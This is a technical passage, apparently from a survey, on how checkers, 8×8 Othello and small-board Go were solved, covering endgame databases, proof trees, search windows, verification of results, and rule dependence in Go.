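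Captured pieces never return, so the positions with at most ten pieces form a closed set, like those with at most seven in chess. Schaeffer's team used retrograde analysis to build databases with the exact WDL values of all 39,271,258,813,439 of them. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, so the databases cover about one in 13 million.

The share of reachable positions is probably larger, because the total counts every way of placing the pieces. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of twelve kings against twelve kings, which no game can reach. About 9 × 10^19 positions have all 24 pieces on the board, and only a small fraction of them can occur in a game.

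*Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes the order in which the program computes positions. Positions with fewer pieces come first. Among positions with the same number of pieces on each side, those with more kings come first, because a checker can become a king but a king never turns back into a checker. Positions are then ordered by the row of each side's most advanced checker, starting with the furthest advanced, since checkers never retreat. This divides the 8.6 trillion positions with five pieces on each side into 630 slices, so no single computation handles more than 171 billion positions.

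Within a slice, the program starts with the captures. Because capturing is compulsory, the best capture gives the position's final value, and this step typically settles more than 60 percent of the positions. The program then looks up the results of advancing the leading checker. If an advance leaves the opponent in a lost position, the original position is a win. If it leads to a draw, the program records "at least a draw", because another move may still win. Finally, the program passes over the slice repeatedly, sometimes more than 100 times, until it finds no more wins or losses. Every remaining position is an exact draw.

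The finished files take up 237 GB, partly because they omit many values. When either player could capture if it were their turn, the compression program replaces the position's value with whatever result makes the file smaller. Such positions typically make up about three-quarters of a slice. As with the Syzygy tables in chess, lookup code has to recover the missing values by searching. The search can be slow when the capture is only a threat, because the code has to try every move for the player whose turn it is.

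The databases don't record how many plies a win takes. Storing that number would take at least a byte per position before compression, and the team preferred to cover more positions. In endings with five kings against three kings and two checkers, the longest win takes 279 plies, but the database marks the position only as a win.

### The proof-tree manager and the solvers

The databases contain only positions with at most 10 of the 24 pieces left. To connect them to the start of the game, Schaeffer's team used a proof-tree manager and solvers. The manager stored the upper part of the proof and used proof-number search to choose positions that needed a value. It sent several hundred positions at a time to the solvers, which ran on an average of 50 computers during the last year of the project.

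For each position, a solver first runs an alpha-beta search with Chinook, the team's checkers program, and then, if necessary, the proof search described in the previous section. The solver may return an exact value, a bound or only an estimate.

A position in which one side is far ahead is probably a win, but proving it can take a lot of work, which is wasted if the position turns out to be irrelevant. The manager therefore starts by treating positions whose estimated scores exceed a threshold in either direction as likely wins or losses. After completing a provisional proof, it raises the threshold and searches again the positions whose scores no longer exceed it. When Schaeffer and colleagues solved their first opening in 2005, they started at 125 points, with a checker worth 100, and raised the threshold by 5 points at a time. Once the threshold exceeds the highest possible score, every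 result in the proof must be proven.

Most of the work went into turning likely results into proven ones. The losing side in a hopeless position can delay the end by giving away pieces or making other terrible moves, and the solver has to follow these lines until they reach the databases. The tree therefore contains many moves that no competent player would choose.

### Nineteen openings

Checkers tournaments assign the first three plies of each game at random because players found that the standard start led to too many draws. There are about 300 such openings. More than 100 duplicate others, and alpha-beta cutoffs remove most of the rest, leaving 19 for the team to solve.

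In the table below, "09-13" means that a piece moves from square 9 to square 13. Black moves first, and the results are from Black's viewpoint. The last column gives the size of the tree after a program removed everything unnecessary for the proof.

| Opening | Result for Black | Positions in the reduced tree |
|---|---|---|
| 09-13 22-17 13-22 | Draw | 275,097 |
| 09-13 21-17 05-09 | Draw | 684,403 |
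| 09-13 22-18 10-15 | Draw | 265,745 |
| 09-13 23-18 05-09 | Draw | 274,376 |
| 09-13 23-19 11-16 | Draw | 358,544 |
| 09-13 24-19 11-15 | Draw | 212,217 |
| 09-13 24-20 11-15 | Draw | 339,562 |
| 09-14 23-18 14-23 | At most a draw | 573,735 |
| 10-14 23-18 14-23 | At most a draw | 336,175 |
| 10-15 22-18 15-22 | At most a draw | 104,882 |
| 11-15 22-18 15-22 | At most a draw | 301,310 |
| 11-16 23-19 16-23 | At most a draw | 565,202 |
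| 12-16 24-19 09-13 | Loss | 49,593 |
| 12-16 24-19 09-14 | At most a draw | 23,396 |
| 12-16 24-19 10-14 | At most a draw | 8,917 |
| 12-16 24-19 10-15 | At most a draw | 13,465 |
| 12-16 24-19 11-15 | At most a draw | 9,730 |
| 12-16 24-19 16-20 | At most a draw | 113,210 |
| 12-16 24-19 08-12 | At most a draw | 107,109 |

Seven openings are proven draws, one is a proven loss, and eleven have only an upper bound.

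All seven draws start with 09-13, and there is one for each of White's replies. For example, the position after 09-13 21-17 05-09 is an exact draw, but the position one ply earlier has only a lower bound. Black can get at least a draw there by playing 05-09, and may have something better.

White's reply 22-17 is different because it forces Black to capture with 13-22. The position after 22-17 is therefore an exact draw, like the position after the capture. White can hold Black to a draw by playing 22-17, and none of White's other replies does better, so the position after 09-13 is also an exact draw.

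Black can thus get a draw from the start by playing 09-13. The remaining openings show that no other first move gets Black more than a draw. Against each of the six other first moves, White needs only one reply that prevents a Black win. In five cases, White's reply forces Black to capture, so a single opening covers all of Black's options. Against 12-16, White plays 24-19, and Black has seven possible answers, which are the last seven rows of the table.

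For the seven positions after Black's first move, the proof therefore gives one exact draw and six upper bounds, each of which leaves open whether the position is a draw or a loss. These bounds are easy to mistake for exact results. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007) reported that all 19 openings end in draws, although one is a proven loss and eleven others may be losses.

The team could also have tried a proof in which White answers 12-16 with 23-19. Black then has to capture, so one opening would have replaced seven. But human analysts thought Black was winning in that line, and the team's preliminary analysis supported that view. The choice of 24-19 determined which positions after 12-16 the proof had to cover.

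Some exact results are not in the table because the team also solved openings that the final proof doesn't use. One of these openings is the White Doctor, which Schaeffer and colleagues proved to be a draw in 2005. It begins so badly for Black that human analysts recommended giving up a checker early, and the proof confirms that this sacrifice draws. The team didn't check whether Black can also draw without it.

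### What the stored checkers tree leaves out

The stored checkers proof tree contains about 10^7 positions. Each represents a search of about 10^7 more, so the solvers examined about 10^14 positions in total, counting repeats. The team kept only the manager's part of the tree because storing every line until it reached a database would have required many tens of terabytes.

A user who follows a line beyond the stored tree has to run the solver again, which takes about two minutes per search. At that rate, 10,000 positions would take one machine two weeks. Some of the answers may be bounds rather than exact values, since the proof often needed only a bound.

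Removing unnecessary positions makes the proof easier to check but less useful as a source of labels. The solvers ran 15,123,711 searches for the 19 openings, while the reduced trees contain 3,301,807 positions without duplicates. Some of the discarded positions presumably had exact values, which took as much work to establish as the values that remained.

Schaeffer's team warned that if one side makes a losing mistake, the proof tree may not show how to win. Like the tic-tac-toe strategy that blocks instead of winning, the proof only has to secure a draw, so it can record "at least a draw" for a position that is a win. If play later reaches ten pieces, the databases give exact values, but they don't correct the earlier position's label.

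Schaeffer and colleagues compared the proof with human analysis by looking up all 428 positions that Richard Fortman's book *Basic Checkers* gives for the White Doctor opening. They found no contradictions, but some of the positions weren't in the proof, and for others it had only the bound "at most a draw" where the book gave a draw. Experts had considered these positions important enough to analyse over 75 years, so the proof would probably give exact values for a much smaller share of a random sample of opening positions.

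A strong solution of checkers would label every position, but storing it would take roughly 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression. Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum that checkers players would love such a database, but that he had neither the patience nor the technology to build it.

### Choosing the positions for the Othello proof

In Othello, players take turns placing discs and flip any opposing discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of their own. The board starts with four discs and 60 empty squares and fills up as the game goes on, so Othello has no small set of endings like the one in checkers. Takizawa instead divided the game at 50 and 36 empty squares.

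The paper doesn't explain these numbers, but Yamana (2024), in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (roughly, "Let's settle in black and white whether Othello is solved"), suggests a reason. Existing programs can search about the last 36 plies exactly, although this takes a lot of computation. They cannot do this from the tenth ply, but they can estimate the results of those positions very accurately. The 14 plies in between are difficult because programs cannot predict the results both quickly and reliably.

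Takizawa first listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting symmetrical positions as one and leaving out those where the player to move has to pass. The Othello program Edax evaluated each for ten seconds, or longer if the score was close to a draw. A selection program then treated these estimates as correct. Working from the start of the game, it followed only the best move wherever the player to move seemed to be winning, and every legal move wherever the position seemed drawn or lost. It selected 2,587 positions. If the estimates for all of them were right, the starting position had to be a draw.

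The proof therefore included fewer than one in a thousand of the positions with 50 empty squares. Where moves had equal scores, the selection favoured positions common in a collection of 61,549 tournament games from 2001 to 2020, so the included positions are not a random sample, and a different tie-breaking rule would have produced a different set.

The selection followed more moves than a minimal proof requires, because at drawn positions it included every move instead of just one drawing move. The positions it visited in the first ten plies should therefore have exact WDL values rather than bounds. If the player to move wins, the proof contains a move that leaves the opponent lost. Otherwise it contains every legal move, and the best of them gives the exact value.

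To verify the 2,587 estimates, Takizawa repeated the process at 36 empty squares. For each estimated position, a program searched 14 discs ahead, using estimates to choose which later positions it needed. Edax solved these to the end of the game. If an exact result differed from its estimate, the program ran the selection again with the exact result, which could make other positions necessary. It stopped when the selection produced no more positions to solve.

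All 2,587 estimates were correct. Proving them took exact searches of 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares, during which Edax examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or roughly a billion for each search. The usual estimate for the whole game is 10^28 positions, so the solved positions with 36 empty squares are about one in 7 × 10^18 of the total. Edax also established values and bounds for many later positions, but the released data cover only positions with 36 empty squares.

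### What the search windows prove

Takizawa ran some Edax searches with the alpha-beta window [−3, +3] and others with [−1, +1], rather than computing the exact score of every position. Edax's author, Richard Delorme, explains in *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a forum thread that ernest (2023) started, that the full range is −64 to +64, but a narrow window is enough to determine who wins.

Edax gives any squares still empty at the end to the winner. The two players' totals then add up to 64, so their difference is always even. The only possible score between −1 and +1 is therefore 0, while −2, 0 and +2 are all possible between −3 and +3. Any other result is a bound.

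| True score | Found with [−1, +1] | Found with [−3, +3] | WDL value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | At least +2 | At least +4 | Exact: win |
| +2 | At least +2 | Exactly +2 | Exact: win |
| 0 | Exactly 0 | Exactly 0 | Exact: draw |
| −2 | At most −2 | Exactly −2 | Exact: loss |
| −10 | At most −2 | At most −4 | Exact: loss |

Both windows contain 0 and have possible scores on either side of it, so a completed search always shows whether a position is won, drawn or lost. If Edax finished every search with one of these windows, all 1.5 billion positions have exact WDL values, which are much more informative than the eleven upper bounds in the checkers table. The exact score is known only for draws and, with the wider window, for positions decided by two discs.

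The search window for a position depended on when Takizawa solved it and how one-sided it looked. At first, all searches used [−3, +3], because the starting position might have been a two-disc win for one side rather than a draw. Takizawa later switched to [−1, +1] for positions with predicted scores below 30, which ran on four cores. More lopsided positions ran on a single core and kept the wider window. Two positions that White wins by two discs could therefore have different records, one with the exact score and one with only a bound.

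This difference matters when studying scores, but not when studying WDL values. Keeping only the positions with exact scores would leave a set in which every game is drawn or almost drawn. Scores also depend on how empty squares are counted. Takizawa's paper defines the score as the difference in discs, so a game that ends 33–30 with one empty square has a margin of 3 by that definition and 4 by Edax's, although the winner is the same.

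The released dataset, *Analyses of the Game of Othello's Positions*, is a 19.79 GB archive. According to its description, it contains enough information to prove that the starting position is a draw and to play without losing. This doesn't guarantee that every entry has an exact value. In the paper's pseudocode, each solved position has a lower and an upper bound on its score. If the files follow this format, a position has an exact WDL value when its bounds are both positive, both negative or both zero. This should be true of every solved position if the windows worked as described, but Takizawa doesn't report how many positions meet this condition, so a researcher should check before relying on the labels.

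Yamana's article describes only what a weak solution needs, which is a bound at some positions and nothing at most others. The search windows required Edax to establish more than that at positions with 36 empty squares. A participant in ernest's thread asked why Takizawa hadn't just shown that each result was at least 0 or at most 0. That would have solved the game, probably faster, but left many positions with only a bound.

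### "Just above the criteria"

Takizawa describes the result as "just above the criteria" for weak solving because of the definition's requirement of reasonable resources. The program that plays Othello without losing consults the stored results while there are more than 36 empty squares, then leaves the rest to Edax. For some close positions with 36 empty squares, Edax needs a lot of computation to find the right move. Takizawa argues that this is still reasonable given how fast personal computers are improving. A table of moves for positions with 35 or fewer empty squares would have reduced the work, but Takizawa chose to announce the result without one.

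The program is not guaranteed to win after an opponent's blunder. It often can in the first few plies. Takizawa's diagram of the opening shows the opponent's moves that keep the draw, and the program has a proven win against any move not shown there. The guarantee is missing in the middle part of the search, between 50 and 36 empty squares. Once the search has found a draw at a position there, it needs only a drawing reply to each remaining move, even if the move is a blunder and another reply would win.

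Positions in the proof should therefore have exact WDL labels in the first ten plies and at 36 empty squares, while many of those in between have only bounds. A program could improve some of these bounds by combining the exact values at 36 empty squares, but only where the proof solved enough of the positions that can follow.

Many of the solved positions are also very one-sided. Takizawa found that a large part of the computation went into positions where Edax predicted a clear winner, and concluded that no proof could skip them by setting a threshold on Edax's estimates. Some took far longer to solve than expected, and Takizawa suspects that Edax makes large, systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. Such positions are useful for testing a network on positions unlike those it was trained on, but the results may not apply to ordinary play.

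### Errors in the checkers computation

Programming errors, faulty hardware and damaged files can corrupt a proof of this size, and the checkers project encountered all three. Schaeffer and colleagues report a faulty processor, bad memory, a disk crash and network errors during the work on the larger databases. They attached a checksum to every 1,024-byte block and verified each file after copying it. At least once a month, a copy failed. They also checked every finished slice against the minimax rule, which took about 40 percent of the computing time.

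In October 2001, Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice independently computed the databases up to eight pieces. Their results differed from those of Schaeffer's team for some seven-piece positions, and the team's database turned out to contain a few thousand wrong values, even though it had passed all of its consistency tests.

In a game with cycles, wrong labels can be consistent with each other, as in the earlier retrograde analysis example, and the checkers databases don't store the depths that would expose them. Whether or not this caused the error, a consistency test alone cannot guarantee that WDL values in checkers are correct. An independent computation can reveal the error unless it contains the same one.

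The team corrected the error before starting on the larger databases. By 2005, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the checkers programmer Ed Gilbert had independently confirmed the nine-piece databases and 30 percent of the ten-piece ones, and was continuing with the rest. The original error affected only a few thousand of the roughly 35 billion positions in the seven-piece databases, or about one label in ten million.

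In August 2004, the team thought it had finished the White Doctor proof, but an inspection showed that the forward search had accidentally left out some positions in which one side was ahead by seven or more checkers. These positions were trivial, but the proof was incomplete without them, and solving them took until January 2005. The team also had a second solver recheck many of the results, and took care that draws by repetition did not lead to wrong values elsewhere in the tree.

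Schaeffer's team also argued that errors don't matter much. If a position 40 plies from the start has the wrong value, the error has to persist through 40 rounds of choosing the best move to change the result of the game, which is extremely unlikely. This argument is good for isolated errors, since most wrong values are on moves that the players would reject anyway. It is weaker for a programming error that affects many positions in the same way. It also applies only to the value of the starting position, so a researcher who uses the values of other positions as labels could still have wrong labels.

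### Checks of the Othello proof

Takizawa makes a similar case for Othello, arguing that nearly all the computation ran on machines with error-correcting memory, that an undetected fault would be very unlikely to change the final result, and that anyone can repeat a suspicious calculation with the public software. The main weakness is that the same program, a modified version of Edax, solved all 1.5 billion positions. If it contained a bug, many of the results could be wrong, and rerunning it would reproduce the same errors.

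Edax normally uses selective pruning when it plays, which means it skips moves that are probably bad. A proof cannot skip moves for that reason, and one participant in ernest's thread was concerned that Takizawa's description of the modifications did not make clear that the modified program had stopped doing so. Delorme replied that the change was to a different technique, which affects speed but not correctness, and that standard Edax already turns off selective pruning when it solves a position to the end. He had tested Edax on thousands of positions from tournament games and was "pretty sure" that its solver was correct.

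Delorme, the author of Edax, later read the modified code and approved it. He also ran both versions on 37 test positions with the window [−1, +1]. The modified program examined 2.94 billion positions and the original 2.95 billion, so the change made little difference to the amount of work. These checks are valuable because he knows the engine best, but he didn't recompute any part of the proof, and he is not the best person to notice his own mistakes in Edax.

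Within two weeks of the preprint, *Othello. Solved* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, presented the draw as settled. But Yamana, who develops the rival program Egaroucid and had no part in the proof, warned in an article written in November 2023 for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed or replicated. He also pointed out that Othello players already expected a draw. Their agreement makes the overall result more plausible, but it is not evidence about individual labels.

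Neither a peer-reviewed version of the 8×8 proof nor an independent recomputation seems to have appeared by October 2026. Takizawa's later work on semi-strong solutions tests its method on 6×6 Othello, so it doesn't check the 8×8 result. It also distinguishes a solution artifact, which provides values and moves, from a proof certificate, which contains whatever else a third party needs to verify them. The certificate can be a program that repeats the missing searches. For the 8×8 proof, this would mean searching 1.5 billion positions again.

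The whole computation would take a single 3 GHz core around 1,300 years at the speed Takizawa gives for Edax, about 12 million positions per second for each gigahertz of clock speed. Takizawa notes that a verifier could save time by using null windows, since the results are now known. But that would confirm only the bounds the proof needs, not every exact WDL value.

Checking a sample takes much less computing time. The same core would need about 28 seconds for the average solved position, so 1,000 randomly chosen positions would take roughly eight hours, although a few difficult ones could make it longer. The check should use a different engine, such as Egaroucid, so that it doesn't repeat an error in Edax. If all 1,000 values agreed, the error rate in the data would very probably be below 0.3 percent. The data would then be accurate enough for most studies that use the values as labels,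 but the proof would still be unverified, because a single wrong value could invalidate it.

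## Small-board Go: values that depend on the rules and on earlier moves

In Go, a position's value can depend on the earlier moves and the rule set, whereas in Connect Four and Othello it depends only on the board and the player to move. Researchers have solved Go only on small boards, with up to 30 intersections instead of the usual 361.

Black and White take turns, with Black moving first. On each turn, a player places a stone on an empty intersection of a grid or passes. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a block, and the empty intersections next to a block are its liberties. A player who fills a block's last liberty captures the block and removes it. The game normally ends after two passes in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins. The scores below are Black's margin, so −1 means White wins by one point.

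### Boards with a computer proof

ICGA's *Go Information*, a page of the International Computer Games Association, lists a solution of the 4×4 board that Sei and Kawashima published in 2000, and Erik van der Werf's solution of the 5×5 board from October 2002. The program behind the 5×5 result was Migos, which van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk (2003) describe as an alpha-beta search that also recognises territory a player is certain to keep. In 2009, van der Werf and Winands, in *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, used an improved version to solve nearly every rectangular board with up to 30 intersections. These are the scores under Chinese rules:

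| Height \ width | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | +8 | +10 | +12 | +14 | +16 | +18 | +4 | +6 |
| 3 | | +9 | +4 | +15 | +18 | +21 | +24 | +5 | at least +6 | |
| 4 | | | +2 | +20 | +8 | +28 | | | | |
| 5 | | | | +25 | +4 | | | | | |

The 3×10 board has only a lower bound, because two months of search on one processor did not produce an upper one. The program identifies positions by a code of limited length, so it could confuse two of them. Van der Werf and Winands estimate the chance of at least one such error in a search of 500 billion positions at 0.04 percent.

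These are weak solutions. On the 5×5 board, where Black wins every point, a minimal proof gives every position the same label, +25. On the 4×6 board, where Black wins by eight, most positions in the proof have only a bound on their value.

Van der Werf solved every opening move on the 5×5 board, so further exact values are known for it. According to his 2004 doctoral thesis, showing that Black loses by one point after opening at b2, diagonally next to the centre, required a 36-ply search that took some days. The opening at c2, directly next to the centre, is worth +3, according to hyu2000's *5x5 Go*.

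### Boards with only expert or engine analysis

The scores experts had published before the computer proofs were all too low: +5 for the 3×7 board, +1 for 4×6, +4 for 4×7, and either 0 or +2 for 5×6. On the 3×7 board, the program found a five-point win at a depth of 23 plies, and the score did not improve until ply 39, when it jumped to +21, so a slightly shorter search would have returned the experts' score.

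The 6×6 board has 36 intersections, just beyond the largest solved board. Migos could not solve it from the empty board. After van der Werf made the first few moves by hand, the program took 13 days to prove that Black wins the resulting position by at least two points. He expected the exact margin to be four, also the result of a line of play that Drange published. Drange later noted that White could cut the margin in this line to one point by playing better.

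Van der Werf and Winands predicted in 2009 that a program like theirs should be able to solve the 6×6 board within five years. Nobody seems to have published such a proof by October 2026, and undated University of Alberta course notes, *review interactive way to go 11-19*, list the 6×6 openings as an open problem. Positions from later in the game are much easier to solve. Migos solved 19 of 24 published 6×6 problems, although for two of them it proved only "at least a draw". Problems with more than 13 stones took a few minutes at most.

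Lists of solved games sometimes include the 7×7 board because the professional player Li Zhe announced a solution in 2015. Huang (2015), in *7x7 Go is weakly solved*, relayed the claim that Black wins by nine points under Japanese rules. Van der Werf replied that such human results were never proofs in a strict sense. Another participant in the discussion, who had read a machine translation of Li's article, agreed that there was no proof but thought the result was about 100 percent likely to be correct.

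The earlier result for 7×7 Go is probably wrong. In 2020, analysis with the Go program KataGo revealed a White move that earlier analysts had missed. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) gives the likely score as +8 under Japanese rules and +9 under Chinese rules, but says these results are not rigorous either. The empty 7×7 board therefore has a good estimate under each rule set but no proven exact value.

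### Scoring and komi

Chinese rules use area scoring, which counts a player's stones and the empty points they surround. Japanese rules use territory scoring, which counts the surrounded points and the stones the player has captured. Van der Werf and Winands estimate that the two methods give results one point apart in roughly half of all games. Under territory scoring, two identical boards can also have different values because one player captured more stones earlier.

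The methods also differ for seki, in which opposing groups both survive because neither player can fill their shared liberties without losing stones. Japanese rules give no points for territory in a seki. Black's two-point win on the 4×4 board depends on a seki, so under Japanese rules the game on that board is a draw.

No fixed correction converts between area and territory scores. Area scoring usually gives Black the same score as territory scoring or one point more. But KataGo's analysis includes a 7×7 position where, after a particular Black move, White can delay two defensive moves until the end of the game. The estimated result is +5 under Chinese (area) rules and +6 under Japanese (territory) rules.

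Komi is the points White receives to make up for moving second. It can change who wins, so a WDL label computed for one komi may be wrong for another. An exact margin normally gives the WDL value for any komi. On the 5×6 board, for example, the margin before komi is +4, so Black wins with a komi of 3.5, draws with 4 and loses with 4.5.

Under the rules of van der Werf and Winands, komi does not change a draw by repetition. On the 2×2 board, either player can force an endless cycle, so the game is still a tie with a komi of 0.5. Subtracting the komi from the listed score of 0 would wrongly make White the winner.

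### One board with two values

Suppose Black (X) and White (O) are playing on a 4×5 board under area scoring, without komi, and it is White's turn:

```
X . X O
X X O O
. X O .
X X O O
. X O .
```

Each player's main group surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent cannot play in either eye, because a stone there would have no liberties, so both groups are safe. Only the top row is undecided.

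The X third from the left has one liberty, the empty point to its left. If White captures that stone by playing there, the top row becomes `X O . O`. Black could then capture the new white stone in the same way and restore the original board, and the players could repeat this forever. The basic ko rule prevents this by forbidding a player from capturing a single stone that has just captured a single stone.

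If Black's last move was in the top left corner, White can capture. Black cannot capture back and has no useful move elsewhere, so Black passes, and White fills the gap. White then controls 11 of the 20 points, so the value is −2.

If Black has just made a ko capture in the top row, White may not recapture. White has to pass, since filling an eye would lose the whole group. Black then fills the gap and controls 11 points, so the value is +2. Black wins here and White wins in the other case, even though the stones and the player to move are the same.

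The basic ko rule stops only cycles of two plies, and longer ones can occur when several kos are on the board. Under van der Werf's version of the Japanese rule, a long cycle is a draw unless one player captures more stones in it, in which case that player wins. Superko rules, which are common in western rule sets, instead forbid any move that recreates an earlier position. Positional superko compares only the stones, while situational superko also takes account of details such as whose turn it is. Van der Werf solved the small square boards with different rules for repetition, always using area scoring:

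| Board | Basic ko only | Japanese ko | Situational superko |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3×3 | +9 | +9 | +9 |
| 4×4 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| 5×5 | +25 | +25 | +25 |

On the 4×4 board with only the basic rule, White can avoid a two-point loss by entering a cycle in which White loses more stones than Black each time around. Japanese ko counts that cycle as a win for Black, and superko forbids it.

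Under superko, a position's value can depend on moves earlier than the last one. Van der Werf gives an example of a board that players can reach by making the same four moves in two different orders. After one order, superko later forbids a reply by White, and Black captures a group and wins by 17 points. After the other, Black cannot follow the same plan and loses by three points.

### Stored values that are wrong for another route

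*A Solution to the GHI Problem for Best-First Search*, by Breuker, van den Herik and colleagues, explains that a solver cannot safely reuse a board's stored value if that value depends on the moves that led to it. The paper calls this the graph-history interaction (GHI) problem.

Suppose a program using superko reaches board C after passing through board B. Black's best move from C would recreate B, so superko forbids it, and the program stores the value of the second-best move, +1. Later the program reaches C by a route that avoids B. The best move is now legal and might be worth +9, but the program finds +1 in its table and doesn't search further. The program can also make the opposite error by storing a value that relies on a move and reusing it where that move is illegal.

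Storing the full history with each board prevents these errors but makes the table much less useful. On the 4×4 board, Migos took 3.3 seconds with Japanese ko and 1.1 hours with superko and full histories. A shortcut that recorded only the number of passes and captures took 14.8 seconds and avoided most errors, but van der Werf notes that this is not enough for a proof. *A solution to the GHI problem for depth-first proof-number search* (Kishimoto and Müller, 2005) later reported a method for Go with situational superko that guarantees correct results with very little overhead.

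The 5×5 result does not depend on solving this problem. A win proven with only the basic ko rule also holds under superko, because the winner can avoid repeating a position. Van der Werf and Winands did not use superko for the larger boards, which let them store all the relevant history compactly.

### What a label has to record

An exact label for a Go position needs more than the stones and a number. It has to specify:

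- the player to move, any point where the ko rule forbids a move, and the number of consecutive passes
- the earlier positions of the game, if the rules include superko
- the number of stones each player has captured, if the rules use territory scoring
- the rules for repetition and scoring, and the komi if the label is a WDL value

Van der Werf cites an estimate that long cycles affect the result of one in 5,000 to 50,000 strong games on the full board, and according to the KataGo project, the choice of ko or superko rule rarely matters in naturally occurring positions. Leaving out the superko history would therefore cause few errors in an ordinary sample. But basic kos are common, and labels that ignored them could give the wrong winner for the 4×5 board above.

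A researcher can avoid part of the difficulty by treating each position as the start of a new game, with no forbidden point and no earlier positions, much as one can reset the counter for the fifty-move rule in chess.

### Proofs that cover many boards

Some local fights on the full 19×19 board have exact results. In a life-and-death problem, one player tries to save certain stones and the other tries to capture them. Older solvers relied on a person to mark the part of the board that mattered. The search was slow if this area was too large, and the answer could be wrong if it was too small. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that find the area automatically.

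Suppose White has to save a group and Black moves first. The program tries a Black move far away and finds a White reply that makes the group unconditionally alive, meaning Black could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. The points this result depends on form a relevance zone. White can give the same reply to any other Black move outside the zone, so the program doesn't need to search those moves. It then tries the Black moves inside the zone. Each line it solves has its own zone, and these zones together make up the zone for the original position.

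The proof holds for every position with the same stones inside the zone. If n points lie outside, up to 3^n boards share the result, although some are illegal. One of the solvers stores these zones as patterns and reuses them wherever they match. It solved 83 of 106 problems from a book by the Go master Cho Chikun within five minutes each, while a version that matched only identical whole boards solved 68. In one problem, reusing patterns reduced the search from 373,086 positions to 12,566.

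The solvers prove whether the stones can live, not the value of the whole position, since a player can save a group and still lose the game. In one problem, the pattern-based solver saved the group by giving up two stones. Cho's book counts that move as a failure because it leaves the player with less territory. In another problem, the book gives a single correct first move, but the solvers proved that a different one also works.

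The result stays the same when the rest of the board changes, so researchers could use these proofs to test whether a network's assessment of a group wrongly changes too.

### A network's errors in solved problems

The solvers use a neural network to guide their search, and Shih and colleagues compared some of its estimates with the proven results. An amateur player chose the seven problems they discuss from the 83 to illustrate different aspects of the solvers' behaviour, so the comparison shows what kinds of error occur but not how often. The network is small and was trained to make groups live quickly rather than to win whole games. Its estimates run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

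One problem requires Black to let White capture several stones and then capture White's stones in return, a technique called *ishinoshita*. After one of the moves, the network's estimate for White was 0.99, although Black had a proven win. In the next position, its estimate for Black was −0.61, which still wrongly favored White.

In another problem, White has to sacrifice three stones in the corner. After White's correct first move, the network estimated the value for Black at 0.99. The search gradually corrected this to −0.95 as it examined the positions that followed. The network had still ranked White's correct move second, with a probability of 0.11.

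Shih and colleagues suggest that the network misjudged these positions because such patterns were too rare in its training data.

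## Between weak and strong: semi-strong solutions and values computed on demand

The 8×8 Othello proof guarantees that a program never loses, but the program may miss a win when its opponent blunders. Takizawa, who knew of no category between weak and strong solutions, proposed "semi-strong solving" in the 2023 paper for software that always makes the best move. The Othello proof doesn't meet that standard. The 2024 paper defines semi-strong solving exactly, gives a search method, and applies both to 6×6 Othello and Connect Four.

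### The certified region

In Takizawa's definition, one player, the optimal agent, always plays a best move, and the other, the free agent, may play any legal move. A position p can have several best moves, so a tie-breaking rule chosen in advance picks one of them, called the canonical move m*(p).

Suppose the first player is the optimal agent. The set R_first is the smallest set of positions that meets these conditions:

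- The starting position is in R_first.
- If p is in R_first and the free agent is to move, then p·m is in R_first for every legal move m.
- If p is in R_first and the optimal agent is to move, then p·m*(p) is in R_first.

R_second is defined the same way, with the second player as the optimal agent. The certified region R is the union of the two sets. A game is semi-strongly solved when the exact value of every position in R is known, along with the canonical move wherever the optimal agent is to move.

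The seven-position game from the section on alpha-beta search shows what R leaves out. The starting position is now called S, and B2 is a loss for Max.

```
S   Max to move: draw
├── A   Min to move: draw
│   ├── A1   draw
│   └── A2   win for Max
└── B   Min to move: loss for Max
    ├── B1   draw
    └── B2   loss for Max
```

The canonical moves are S to A, A to A1 and B to B2.

| Position | Reachable with Max as optimal agent | Reachable with Min as optimal agent | In R |
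|---|---|---|---|
| S | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| B1 | No | No | No |
| B2 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only B1 is outside R. The game reaches it only if Max gives up a draw by moving to B and Min then gives up a win. In a longer game, the positions that follow B1 would also be outside R, unless another order of moves led to them. The game stays in R however many mistakes one player makes, as long as the other makes none.

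Players can leave R without making two mistakes, because an equally good move also counts as a deviation if the tie-breaking rule doesn't select it. Suppose B2 were a win for Max. B would then be a draw, and moving to A or B would be equally good for Max. The position outside R would be B2 if the rule selects A, and A2 if it selects B. Two strong players can therefore leave R early in a game without either making an error.

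R is closely related to the minimal proof tree. In the earlier example with ten moves per position and six plies, the minimal proof covered 1,437 of the 111,111 unfinished positions and gave only a bound for nearly all of them. If both strategies in that proof always choose canonical moves, these 1,437 positions are exactly the unfinished ones in R. A semi-strong solution gives exact values for all of them but no values for the other unfinished positions.

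A canonical move preserves the value of a position, and a move by the free agent can only preserve it or improve it for the optimal agent, so the optimal agent never stands worse than at the start of the game. Since the first player wins Connect Four, every position in R_first is a win for the first player, and all the draws and second-player wins in R come from R_second.

### Why a semi-strong solution lies between the other two

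Any strong solution is also a semi-strong one. Every position in R is reachable, so a strong solution includes its value and the values of all positions one move later. A program can use these values to find the best moves and apply the tie-breaking rule.

Any semi-strong solution is also a weak one. If the first player always makes the canonical move, the game never leaves R_first, whatever the second player does. No position reached this way is worth less to the first player than the starting position, so the first player gets at least the value of the game. Takizawa proves this for the first player. The same argument with R_second gives the second player a strategy, so both sides have one, as Allis requires.

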